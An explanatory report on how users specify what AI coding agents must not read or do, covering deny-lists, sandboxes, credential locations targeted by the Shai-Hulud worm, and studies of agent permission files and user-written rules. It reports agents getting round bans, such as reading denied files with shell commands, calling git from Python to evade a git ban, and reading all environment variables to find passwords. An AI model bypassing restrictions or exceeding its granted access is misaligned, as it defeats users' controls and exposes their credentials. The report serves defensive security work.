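# Can users correctly specify what an AI agent must not touch?

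## What the user is asked to specify

An AI coding agent is a program in which a large language model works on a software project largely by itself. It reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the output until it has completed the task. Well-known examples are Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These agents often run on the user's own computer, and many let the user write down beforehand what the agent must not read or do.

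A developer starts an agent in a folder of source code and asks it to fix a failing build. Elsewhere in the developer's home folder are a private key that logs in to the company's servers and a file of access keys for a cloud account. The build needs neither. But the operating system decides which files a program may open based on the user account it runs under, and the agent runs under the developer's account, so it can open any file the developer can. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) makes this point about agents on personal laptops and adds that an agent that finds login credentials can also use them. Some products ask before the agent reads a file outside the project folder, but the operating system itself does not prevent it.

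Specifying what an agent must not touch matters even when the agent is not hostile. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In one, a user asked for a file in the project and the agent searched the entire home directory.

### Two routes to the same file

The model produces text and cannot open anything on its own. Some of that text is a structured request, known as a tool call, to read a certain file or run a certain command. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then issues the next request. Since every request passes through the harness, it is the obvious place to put the user's rules.

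An agent can reach files through the harness's built-in file tools or its shell tool. The built-in tools perform a fixed set of operations, such as reading, editing and searching. The harness's own code carries out these operations, so it can check the requested path against the user's rules before opening anything. The shell tool runs any command a person could type at a terminal. The harness can check only the command's text, which may reveal little about what the command will do. For example, `python3 setup.py` starts a program that can open any number of files not named in the command. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, both routes lead to the same files, including secrets, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

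Zhong and colleagues give an example of a command that does far more than its text suggests. An agent runs `cargo build`, the ordinary command for compiling a Rust project. An attacker has tampered with one of the project's outside libraries, and the library's build script quietly reads the user's SSH key (the private key for logging in to other machines) and changes the user's shell configuration. If the harness asks for approval first, the user sees a routine build command.

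### The vocabulary of rules

Products use the terms of this field loosely, so it helps to fix them. In the examples, `~` stands for the user's home folder.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Anything that grants access when presented: a password, API key, access token or private key. "Secret" means the same | The private key in `~/.ssh/id_rsa` |
| Deny-list | A list of what the agent may not read or do, with everything unlisted permitted | "Not `~/.ssh` and not `~/.aws`" |
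| Allow-list | A list of what the agent may read or do, with everything unlisted refused | "Only `~/code/app`" |
| Default-deny | A design that refuses any access no rule has permitted. The opposite is default-allow | With no rules written, the agent can open no files |
| Path rule | A rule that names files or folders, often with wildcards | `Read(~/.ssh/**)` |
| Command rule | A rule that matches the text of a command before it runs | `Bash(sudo*)` |
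| Sandbox | Limits that the operating system enforces on what a program, and the programs it starts, can reach | A script cannot open `~/.ssh`, whatever language it is in |

Both sample rules come from a settings block for Claude Code in lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin. "Bash" is Claude Code's shell tool, and `sudo` runs a command with administrator rights. The same block has a section labelled `allow`, which lists what the agent may do without asking. It is not quite an allow-list in the table's sense, because a separate default setting determines what happens when no rule matches an action.

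A real configuration can mix the two kinds of list. One sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions*, the documentation for access profiles in Codex, is default-deny. It lets commands read the minimal system paths that common tools need and write inside the project, and grants no other file access. Inside the project, it also has a small deny-list that forbids every file whose name ends in `.env`.

### A published deny-list

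Users seldom publish their own settings, but researchers sometimes do so that others can replicate their work. In one experiment in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 published estimates, giving them anything from the research question alone to the complete original materials. Comparing these conditions made sense only if agents given less information could not fetch the rest. Nobody approved each step as the agents worked, so the restrictions had to be set beforehand. The paper's appendix prints the Claude Code settings, which include a `deny` section of eleven lines.

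| Rule | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| `WebSearch` | Searching the web with the built-in search tool |
| `WebFetch` | Opening web pages with the built-in tool for that |
| `Bash(curl:*)` | Any command that starts with `curl`, a program for transferring data over the internet |
| `Bash(wget:*)` | The same for `wget`, a download program |
| `Bash(fetch:*)` | The same for `fetch`, another one |
| `Read(~/.ssh/**)` | Reading anything in the folder where SSH keeps its login keys |
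| `Read(~/.aws/**)` | Reading anything in the folder where Amazon's cloud tools keep access keys |
| `Read(~/.env)` | Reading one file, `.env`, directly in the home folder. Files of this name hold settings for programs, often with passwords or API keys among them |
| `Read(~/.gnupg/**)` | Reading anything in the folder of GnuPG, a program for encrypting and signing, which keeps private keys there |
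| `Edit(~/.bashrc)` | Changing the commands that run whenever the user opens a Bash terminal |
| `Edit(~/.zshrc)` | The same for Zsh, another shell |

The two asterisks in a path rule cover everything below the folder at any depth, and `:*` at the end of a command rule covers any continuation of the command. The two `Edit` lines guard against the other half of the `cargo build` attack rather than protecting credentials. In that half, a program writes instructions into a startup file, and they run when the user next opens a terminal.

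The `allow` section of the same file is much broader than this list. It contains `Read(*)`, `Edit(*)`, `Write(*)` and `Bash(*)`, which permit every read, edit, write and command. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks deny rules before allow rules, so the eleven deny lines take precedence wherever they match. The harness allows every other read, edit, write and command by default.

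Alizadeh and colleagues describe the settings differently. According to their methods section, the agents could access only a working directory on the machine, and the settings files permitted only the commands the analysis required. However, the printed Claude Code file permits all commands and leaves the home folder readable except for the four places it names. It turns on the sandbox, but Anthropic documents that sandbox as limiting where commands can write while letting them read the entire computer, including credential files, except for directories that someone has denied. The experiment may well have had further confinement that the appendix does not print. Still, the researchers had a strong reason to get isolation right, and their description of what they had forbidden does not match the printed rules.

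### What a correct specification needs

The user's rules keep the agent from reading a key in `~/.ssh` only if the user knows the key is there and needs protecting, the user writes a rule that actually covers it, and something applies that rule every time anything on the agent's side tries to open the file.

The protected set is everything on the machine that the user would not want the agent to read, whether or not the user has listed it. A deny-list is complete only if it covers the whole set, which is harder than naming an obvious item such as an SSH key. Anthropic states that Claude Code's sandbox, which is off by default, has no built-in list of credentials to deny, and that its credential settings restrict only the files and variables the user enters.

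A user can know exactly what to protect and still write a rule that protects something else, because path conventions differ between products. Suppose a developer called Alice adds the deny rule `Read(/Users/alice/.ssh/**)` to her personal settings for Claude Code. On most systems, a path with a leading slash starts from the top of the disk. Anthropic explains that in these rules a single slash starts from a folder associated with the settings file, and a path from the top of the disk needs two slashes. Alice's rule therefore applies to a folder inside `~/.claude` that almost certainly does not exist.

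A rule about what the agent must not touch also has to be enforced. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of slides on the principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, defines the requirement, called *complete mediation*, as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule `Read(~/.ssh/**)` does not achieve this alone. In Claude Code, it applies to the built-in tools and to the file commands that the harness recognises in the shell, such as `cat` and `head`, but Anthropic notes that it does not apply to a Python script that opens the file itself. With the sandbox on, the harness adds the denied paths to the limits the operating system enforces, so the script fails too. The `~/.ssh` line in the social scientists' file is therefore much stronger than the identical line in the settings of a user who never turned the sandbox on.

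Such gaps are common in practice. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a restriction on the built-in tools did not apply to the shell, so an agent that was denied a file through the read tool could print it with `cat`. Agents can get around bans on commands in a similar way. Vyskočil and colleagues cite reports of agents that bypassed a ban on the `git` command by calling git's functions from a Python script. They say it makes no difference whether an agent does this maliciously or just to finish the job.

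A sentence in the prompt, such as "do not read my SSH key", meets the first two needs but fails at enforcement, because it is a request to the model that the harness does not check. Of the 290 reports, 56 involved a model that failed to follow explicit instructions. In 28 of those, the instruction was no longer in the model's context because the harness had dropped it when condensing a long session to save space.

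### Why reading matters most for credentials

Of the 207 reports that showed confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, Zhong and colleagues classed 44% as unwanted writes, 39% as deletions and 17% as leaks of secrets. The 17% probably understates how often leaks happen, because users notice and publicly report an emptied folder more readily than a leaked key. In 8% of the reports where it was clear whether the user had noticed the harm, the user never did. These were typically credential thefts that security researchers uncovered.

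Lost files can sometimes be recovered. Where a report made clear whether recovery was possible, the damage was easy to undo in 31% of cases, for instance by going back to a version saved in git, and repairable with substantial effort in another 29%. Exposing a secret, however, cannot be undone. The harness passes the contents of a file the agent reads to the model, which for a commercial service means sending them to the provider's computers. A malicious script can send them anywhere it can reach. If the secret is a key, the user can cancel it and issue a new one, but only after learning of the leak, and this does not reverse anything already done with the old key.

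Users can therefore undo a bad edit afterwards, but a bad read has to be prevented. For this reason YoloFS, an experimental filesystem for agents by Zhong and colleagues, holds back all changes until the user has reviewed them but stops sensitive reads when the agent attempts them. It asks the user about any access that no rule covers. Zhong and colleagues chose this approach because they doubt that anyone can write a suitable policy upfront, since the files an agent needs depend on the task and neither the user nor the harness can fully predict them.

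Asking also has a weakness, because people stop reading the questions. Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers who must confirm each command to eventually choose "allow all", and in 80 of the 290 reports the user had let actions through automatically. An agent that works unattended for an hour has nobody to ask. Protection then depends largely on what the user wrote before the agent started, without knowing which files the task would touch or which commands the model would choose. Can a user in that position identify everything that needs protecting, write rules that name all of it, and make sure those rules hold on every access?

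## Where credentials are stored on developer machines

A developer's tools log in to many services, such as the cloud account, the database and the server that holds the team's code. Nobody is there to type a password when a script runs unattended, so most tools save a credential and reuse it. Each tool has its own place to store credentials, and the operating system keeps no list of these places. Before users can list what an agent must not read, they have to find out where each tool stores its credentials.

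### The kinds of place

| Kind of place | What it can hold | Why a credential is there |
|---|---|---|
| `.env` files in project folders | Database passwords, API keys | The developer writes them there for the program under development to read |
| Home-folder settings of cloud tools | Access keys and login tokens for cloud accounts | The tool saves them when the user logs in |
| Settings of package tools | Tokens for downloading private packages or publishing new ones | The same |
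| The SSH folder | Private keys for logging in to other machines | The program that generates keys puts them there |
| Shell history | Any password typed as part of a command | The shell records commands so that the user can call them up again |
| Caches and build output | Login tokens, copies of project settings | Tools save logins to avoid repeating them, and build tools copy settings into the finished product |
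| Editor settings | Connection details for databases and servers | Editor extensions save what the user enters |
| Files written by or for AI tools | Any of the above | The harness saves commands and sessions, and users paste in keys for the agent |

Developers normally know about a project's `.env` file because they wrote it. The file holds passwords so that they don't have to be in the source code, and the program reads them when it starts. The developer tells git to leave the file out of the repository, the copy of the project and its history that the team shares. This keeps the passwords off the code-hosting site GitHub, but they are still stored in plain text in the project folder, where the agent works. A project may have several such files, for instance one for testing and one for the live service, and the files remain in the folders of old projects.

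Cloud and package tools save their credentials at login. The developer may have logged in once, years ago, and the tool has silently used the saved token ever since. SSH keys are a little different because the user can encrypt the key file with a passphrase, which makes a copy of the file useless on its own. But keys for automated jobs often have no passphrase, since nobody is there to type it.

Credentials also end up in other places as a by-product of ordinary work. If a developer types a command with a password in it, the shell saves the password in its history file. Build tools for websites can copy values from `.env` into the finished program. Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor, keeps earlier versions of saved files, which can include `.env`, in a folder outside the project. Developers didn't decide to store credentials in these places, so they are unlikely to remember that the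 credentials are there.

### Credentials outside files

A path rule can only name files, and some credentials are not stored in files. The most common case is environment variables, named values that a program receives from the program that started it. Developers use them to pass API keys to their tools. If the user's terminal has a cloud key in a variable, a harness started from that terminal automatically receives it, and so does every command the harness runs, unless something removes it along the way. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports on an agent that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the machine's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords.

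The source code of Shai-Hulud, a worm, shows more fully which credentials are stored outside files. The worm spreads through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers download packages. When a developer installs an infected package, its install script collects whatever credentials it can find, and the worm uses any publishing tokens among them to infect more packages. In May 2026 what appeared to be the worm's complete source code turned up on GitHub, and Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) analyses it.

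The worm searches most of the file types in the table above: cloud logins, SSH keys, package tools, shell histories, `.env` files and the settings of AI tools. It also collects secrets without searching the disk. It copies every environment variable, and it runs GitHub's own command-line tool with the option that prints the user's saved login token, which works wherever the tool stores the token. On GitHub's build machines, it reads secrets from the memory of the running build process.

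A login stored on a developer's machine can also give access to secrets stored elsewhere. Once the worm has a working login for Amazon's cloud, it requests every value the login can open from the secret stores in all 17 default regions. It does the same with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, and Vault, a server for storing secrets. An agent running under the developer's account could make the same requests with the same login. If a user forgets to put one home-folder file off limits, the access key in it may therefore expose hundreds of passwords that were never on the machine.

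### What one theft collected

The best counts of credentials on real machines come from a theft, because few people would let a researcher search their home folder. On 24 November 2025, Shai-Hulud 2, a second version of the worm, spread through npm and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, analysed 20,649 of these repositories.

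The worm searched each machine with TruffleHog, a free program that looks for text resembling credentials, and collected 8.3 million finds, many of them false. For example, TruffleHog reported many logins for the file-sharing service Box, all of which came from a JavaScript library that the worm had brought with it. GitGuardian ran the finds through its own detection software, also searched the copied environment variables, and ended up with 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 unique secrets.

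GitGuardian then tested the secrets it could, and 3,760 of them, or 11% of the unique secrets, were still valid. The share valid on the day of the theft was probably higher, because many owners seem to have cancelled theirs before GitGuardian checked. Some kinds of credential are also hard to test. A key for a well-known service has a recognisable format and can be checked with the provider, but a bare password may not show which system it opens.

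GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) breaks the theft down by machine. The bars of its chart add up to 6,943 machines, of which 44% held more than 10 secrets and 5% more than 100. GitGuardian uses these figures to describe a typical developer workstation, but 59% of the machines were build servers, which automatically test and package code whenever someone changes it. (GitGuardian's earlier figure of about 20% counted only GitHub's build machines.) The chart does not show the remaining personal machines, roughly 2,850 of them, separately. A build server may hold more credentials than a laptop, because it needs them to publish software, or fewer, because nobody has spent years installing things on it.

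All 6,943 machines belonged to malware victims who had installed an infected npm package within a short period, so the sample is bound to overrepresent JavaScript developers, as well as people and servers that install new versions quickly. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells software that searches developers' machines for credentials. That interest may explain why a chart made up mostly of build servers appears under a heading about workstations, but it is no reason to reject the counts.

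The count per machine is also hard to interpret because it may include copies of the same secret. The machines held at least 125,000 secrets in total, counting each machine at the lowest number in its band of the chart. That is nearly four times the 33,185 unique secrets in the earlier analysis. Unless the later report used a looser definition, either the chart counts copies of a secret on the same machine separately, or many machines held the same secrets, as one company's build servers easily could. A machine listed with "more than 10 secrets" may therefore have held fewer than 10 different ones.

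Other errors lower the count. The worm's search of local files ran in only about two-thirds of infections, and a step meant to collect cloud credentials almost always returned nothing. For many machines, the count therefore comes almost entirely from environment variables.

GitGuardian also writes that each live secret appeared in roughly eight different locations on average. This average seems to cover everything GitGuardian collected, so the eight locations may not all be on one developer's disk. The sentence follows the totals for the whole dataset, and 294,842 occurrences divided by 33,185 secrets is 8.9.

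The worm made many of those copies itself. It needed a valid GitHub token to upload anything, and it stored that token with the stolen data. If a victim had no token, the worm searched GitHub for an earlier victim's upload and reused the token stored there, so one person's token could end up in many strangers' repositories. Secrets can exist in several places on one disk, which affects whether a list can be complete, but the figure of eight does not measure how often they do.

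### A search list that more than doubled

The worm family carries a built-in list of file locations to search. GitGuardian (2026) compared the list in the source code that appeared in May 2026 with the one in a version that began to spread on 4 August.

| Operating system | Locations in the published code | Locations in the August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 89 | 290 |
| macOS | 88 | 129 |
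| Windows | 12 | 50 |
| Total | 189 | 469 |

The May version already looked for settings of a few AI tools, including Claude Code. Much of what the August version added covers other AI agents, including Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini; programs that build and deploy software, such as Jenkins and CircleCI; more cloud providers, such as Hetzner and Alibaba Cloud; and more cryptocurrency tools.

Part of the growth has other causes. On Linux, the earlier version searched only the current user's home folder, while the new one tries to search the folders of every user, including administrators. On macOS and Windows, the additions mostly bring the lists closer to the existing Linux list.

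The list shows places worth checking, but a location's inclusion is not evidence that anyone has found a secret there. Most developers have never used most of this software, so most of the locations will not exist on any given machine. The total of 469 also combines three operating systems, so a tool that runs on all three can appear three times. Only the 290 Linux entries apply to a Linux laptop. But some entries contain wildcards and can match many files. For example, one entry in the May version covers every `.env` file at any depth below the starting folder.

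The list grew by 280 locations in three months mainly because the worm's authors learned more about where to look. Jenkins, for example, is well over a decade old, and people stored credentials in it long before the worm's authors added it. They steal credentials on purpose and can revise their list after every campaign, yet in May it still had large gaps. An ordinary user writing a deny-list also has to work out where credentials are stored, with much less practice.

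### Permission files that contain passwords

AI agents are on the worm's list because they create files that contain credentials. The clearest case is a permission rule that a user makes for the agent and that includes a password. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code why a database is slow. The agent proposes a command that connects to the database and contains the password. Claude Code asks for permission, and the developer, who expects to see this question again, chooses "Yes, and don't ask again".

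Claude Code then saves a rule that allows the command, in a file called `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. Anthropic says the harness creates this file the first time a user gives such a standing approval. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) explains that the saved rule is sometimes a general pattern but often the full command, word for word. In that case the file contains the password in plain text, which makes it another file the agent should not read.

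In early November 2026 the security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for copies of this file. News reports give different totals for the secrets it found. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the permission files and 1,160 elsewhere, a total of 2,282. According to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), 1,122 is the number of permission files, and they held 1,379 different secrets. Adding the 1,160 found elsewhere gives 2,539.

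| Where Apiiro looked | Different secrets found |
|---|---|
| Current copies of the permission file (104,185 copies, of which 1,122 held a secret) | 1,379 |
| Earlier versions of the file in the projects' history | 734 more |
| Shared settings files, saved agent conversations and other places | 426 more, by subtraction |
| Total | 2,539 |

Of the 1,379 secrets, 379 were database passwords, the largest group. Another 43 were SSH logins for public servers, and 23 were keys for Amazon's cloud. Apiiro counted a secret as real if it matched the format of a provider's keys or appeared next to the address of a publicly reachable server. It did not try any of them, so the number that still worked is unknown, although one organisation it contacted confirmed that its key was live. Apiiro sells security products, as do most of the organisations that publish such counts.

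Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, Claude Code was the only one it confirmed as saving full approved commands in a project file by default. This behaviour comes from the harness rather than a particular model, and Apiiro reproduced it with two recent Claude models. A user who switches agents can therefore end up with passwords saved in a new place without doing anything differently.

About 1.1% of the public copies held a secret. Claude Code tries to keep the file private by adding it to the user's own list of files that git should ignore. That list is not copied to other computers with the project, and it has no effect on a file already committed to the repository. The copies on GitHub are the ones this measure did not keep private, so the rate may differ for copies that never left the developer's machine. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys*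 (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, replied that people had created and committed these files by hand. Apiiro found signs that the agent often did so. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file.

Who committed the file matters little to a user writing a deny-list, because the password was on the developer's machine before it was on GitHub. But the 1.1% rate in public files can't be used to estimate the rate in private copies, because people who publish their permission files may be careless, which would raise the public rate, or may have looked through the file first, which would lower it.

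A smaller count suggests how much the rate can vary. Lakera's *your ai coding assistant just shipped your api keys* describes a search for the same file in packages published on npm, where it can end up when a project's settings are packaged along with its code. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of roughly 46,500 packages contained the file, and that 33 of those files, about one in 13, held live credentials. The numbers are small, and Lakera searched a different population from Apiiro's.

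Software that searches for secrets finds only some of these credentials. Apiiro ran two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files known to contain a secret. IT Post reports that gitleaks flagged 564 of them, TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither flagged 215. Scanners are good at recognising keys with a fixed format, but a database password in the middle of a command can look like any other word. Shai-Hulud 2 used TruffleHog to search local files, so the victims' machines probably held many passwords that are missing from GitGuardian's counts.

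### Instruction files and saved conversations

Coding agents also read an instruction file at the start of each session, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code or `GEMINI.md` for Google's Gemini CLI. Developers use this file to describe the project and its conventions, and some paste in a working key so that the agent can run the program. The security company Radware repeatedly found notes on fixing an "invalid key" error that showed a placeholder as the wrong value and the developer's real key as the right one.

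Radware's *The New .env* measures how often instruction files in public repositories contain credentials. The researchers collected about 100,000 of these files and ran a deliberately broad text search, which flagged 24,441. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, sorted the matches, and the researchers reviewed everything it marked as real. This left about 100 confirmed credentials for outside services and about 300 weak ones, such as passwords for a test database. Some providers offered a harmless way to test a key. Of the keys tested this way that gave a clear result, 60% still worked.

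Radware says in its summary that about 0.7% of files of one common type contained a real credential. That type is `AGENT.md`, and the figure includes the weak credentials. The confirmed ones alone number 24 in 14,289 files, or 0.17%. The study covers nine file types but not `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, so it gives no rate for Claude Code's instruction files or for the most common file name among other agents. Radware rightly calls its totals lower bounds, since GitHub's search is incomplete and the text search misses some keys. Radware sells a product that monitors sensitive information passing through agents.

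Radware concludes that people typed in more than eight in ten of these keys, because only 10% to 16% of the commits that introduced a key showed any sign of AI authorship. But a person can commit text that an agent wrote without leaving such a sign, so the true share may be lower. Whoever typed the key, the user has to remove it from the file. A deny-list can't usefully cover the file, because the harness loads its instructions into the model's context in every session, and an agent that couldn't see them would lose the developer's guidance.

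Agents also record their sessions. Radware found that some agents save keys in memory files, which carry information from one session to the next, and Apiiro found secrets in conversation transcripts that users had stored in their repositories. A full transcript contains whatever the agent read or printed, so if an agent reads a `.env` file once, the harness may leave a second copy of the passwords in a folder the user has never opened.

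### Keys for connecting agents to other services

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data, such as a search engine, a database or a company's chat system. It came into wide use in early 2025. For each service, the harness connects to a program called an MCP server, which passes the agent's requests on to the service. The server usually has to log in to the service, and developers commonly give it a credential by writing one into the configuration file that lists the harness's MCP servers.

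In its 2026 report, GitGuardian counted 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files. Among those still valid, Google API keys were the most common kind (19%), followed by PostgreSQL connection strings (14%), which often contain the database password. Keys for web search services made up much of the rest. The total doesn't show how likely any one configuration file is to hold a key, but it does show that many users put keys directly in the file. They could have the file refer to an environment variable instead, but the agent could still reach the credential.

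Some of these files are in the project folder, and others are in the home folder. Claude Code keeps a file called `.claude.json` in the home folder, which according to Anthropic contains the user's login session, the MCP servers the user has set up, settings for each project and various caches. Claude Code also automatically backs up its configuration files and keeps the five most recent backups. A user who deletes a key from the file may still have a copy of it in a backup.

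## What users' lists cover and leave out

The available counts suggest that few users write deny-lists, although the lowest figure is weaker evidence of this than it appears.

### How many users write rules

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found 6,145 files that configure a coding agent. Only 31 of these files, about 0.5%, declared explicit permissions. In the same sample, 33% of workflow files, which tell GitHub's servers how to build and test a project automatically, declared explicit permissions. Madatha concludes that developers rarely use an agent's permission settings even when the product offers them.

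The two kinds of file are hard to compare because a workflow file is the normal place to state what an automated job may do, while many of the agent files are instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, where nobody would expect to find permissions. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) lists instruction files and settings files as separate mechanisms, and the settings files are much rarer. A dataset from the same group, *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026), contains 9,470 instruction files and 472 settings files.

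Madatha's program also looked for lists of allowed tools, so it may have missed files that only forbid things. It relied on text patterns, and 6 of its 37 matches in agent files were false positives. Madatha calls the result indicative rather than definitive, which seems right.

Counting the repositories that have a settings file gives a better estimate of how many projects publish permission rules. Galster and colleagues found settings files in 415 of the 2,525 repositories that use Claude Code, so at most 16.4% of these projects publish such rules. The true share may be lower because Claude Code keeps other options in the same file, so the file may contain no permissions. In a repository that uses several agents, the settings file may also belong to a different agent.

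In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) counted 24,453 public repositories with deny-lists for Claude Code. They analysed 1,709 lists of forbidden commands, which held 13,332 rules in total, or just under eight per list.

All of these counts cover public repositories, which usually don't contain the rules that matter most for credentials. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises teams to put shared rules in the project's `.claude/settings.json`. Personal rules for one project go in a local file that the user does not commit, and rules for all of a user's projects go in `~/.claude/settings.json`. A rule about `~/.ssh` concerns one person's computer, so it belongs in `~/.claude/settings.json`. Few people publish that file, so nobody can tell from GitHub how many developers have such a rule.

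### Rules written as prose

Many users tell the agent what to avoid by writing it in the instruction file. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), one in four popular, active GitHub projects has such a file.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files and extracted every line or sentence with a word such as "must", "never" or "only". A language model then classified 870 of these as security rules, and they came from 201 of the files (42%). The true share of files with a security rule is probably higher, because the extraction caught only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files that a person read in full.

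Yan also asked whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce each rule without extra code. Two security practitioners independently judged a sample of 180 extracted lines. When they required the control to cover the whole rule, 4.4% of the security rules had a matching control. Under looser standards, 14% to 17% did.

The rule "Do not run rails credentials", for example, had a match, since a command rule can block that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" had none, because Claude Code's rules can match commands and file paths but cannot check whether a commit contains a password. Users therefore can't put everything they want to forbid in a deny-list, however carefully they write it. Most projects in the sample are recent and little known, so the rates may differ in large, established ones.

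Written rules can also make an agent less restricted, so having them doesn't show that a user has limited the agent. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public agent setups and found 67 whose settings pre-approve very broad commands, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program without asking. The 67 are 2.5% of all the setups but 12.6% of the 533 that had a settings file or hooks (scripts that run at fixed points in a session). The study did not check whether these grants were accidental or whether other limits applied.

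### One list compared with what thieves search for

No published study seems to have tallied which files and folders users forbid, but a single list can at least show the kinds of gap to expect. Alizadeh and colleagues printed an eleven-line deny-list that has four rules against reading files. The table compares those four rules with the kinds of location that the Shai-Hulud worm searches, plus GnuPG, which the deny-list names.

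| Kind of location | Example | Rule in the list |
|---|---|---|
| SSH keys | `~/.ssh/id_rsa` | `Read(~/.ssh/**)` |
| Keys for Amazon's cloud | `~/.aws/credentials` | `Read(~/.aws/**)` |
| GnuPG's private keys | `~/.gnupg` | `Read(~/.gnupg/**)` |
| Logins for other clouds | `~/.config/gcloud`, `~/.azure` | None |
| Tokens for package registries | `~/.npmrc`, `~/.pypirc` | None |
| The project's own `.env` | `~/code/app/.env` | None. `Read(~/.env)` covers a different file |
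| Shell history | `~/.bash_history` | None |
| Files of AI tools | `~/.claude.json` | None |
| Settings of build and deployment tools | `~/.circleci/cli.yml` | None |
| Cryptocurrency wallets | Varies by program | None |
| Environment variables | A cloud key set in the terminal | None. A path rule cannot cover them |

The list covers three well-known folders completely. It leaves most other kinds of location unprotected, including the project's `.env` file. The rule for `~/.env` suggests that whoever wrote the list had such files in mind, but few developers keep one directly in the home folder.

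These gaps may not have been mistakes, since the researchers wrote the list to keep an experiment fair and their machines may have had no Google login or npm token to protect. But people also reuse lists in settings the original writers never considered. The same eleven lines appear in the same order in the appendix of *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), as part of a guide to setting up a Claude Code project. A reader who follows the guide on a personal laptop gets a list with the same gaps.

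Other lists have different gaps. A sample in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* names the project's `.env`, a folder called `secrets` and `~/.ssh`. Chen and Lin print six rules from an open-source project, all of which stop commands such as `cat` and `grep` from reading files with `.env` in the name. Each writer seems to have started from whichever credentials came to mind, such as a project's settings or the keys in the home folder.

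The ratio of the four read rules to the 469 locations on the worm's list, less than 1%, is not a meaningful score because most of those locations do not exist on any one machine. The rules and the entries also differ in scope, since three of the four rules cover a whole folder while an entry on the worm's list may be a single file.

The same four rules can be adequate on one machine and nearly useless on another. They cover every credential on a laptop that holds only an SSH key and a set of Amazon keys in their usual folders, but they miss both logins if the owner instead uses Google's cloud and publishes packages on npm. Nobody appears to have published a proper score, which would take the credentials actually present on many users' machines and count how many of them each user's own rules cover.

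### What people choose when they write rules in advance

People may leave something off a list by oversight, or because they are reluctant to forbid it before they know whether they will need it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested what people do when they can set permissions in advance. In the study, 113 US residents, none of whom worked in the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping.

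The assistant attempted 18 actions. The participant's instructions required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond the request, which Yan calls overreach. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet and read the participant's recent bank transactions.

Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

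| | Approving each action | Review by a model | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all of the required actions.

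So much overreach got through because participants mostly chose "ask" rules, which leave the decision until the assistant asks for approval. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 participants faced 245 attempts at overreach. "Never" rules stopped 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 to the participants, who approved 133. These approvals accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

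Participants with their own rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. This comparison is a little unfair, because the participants most opposed to an action could rule it out with "never" and so were not asked about it. But that can't explain the gap in overall protection, because the 39.6% in the table already includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Yan's data do not show why participants with their own rules approved more.

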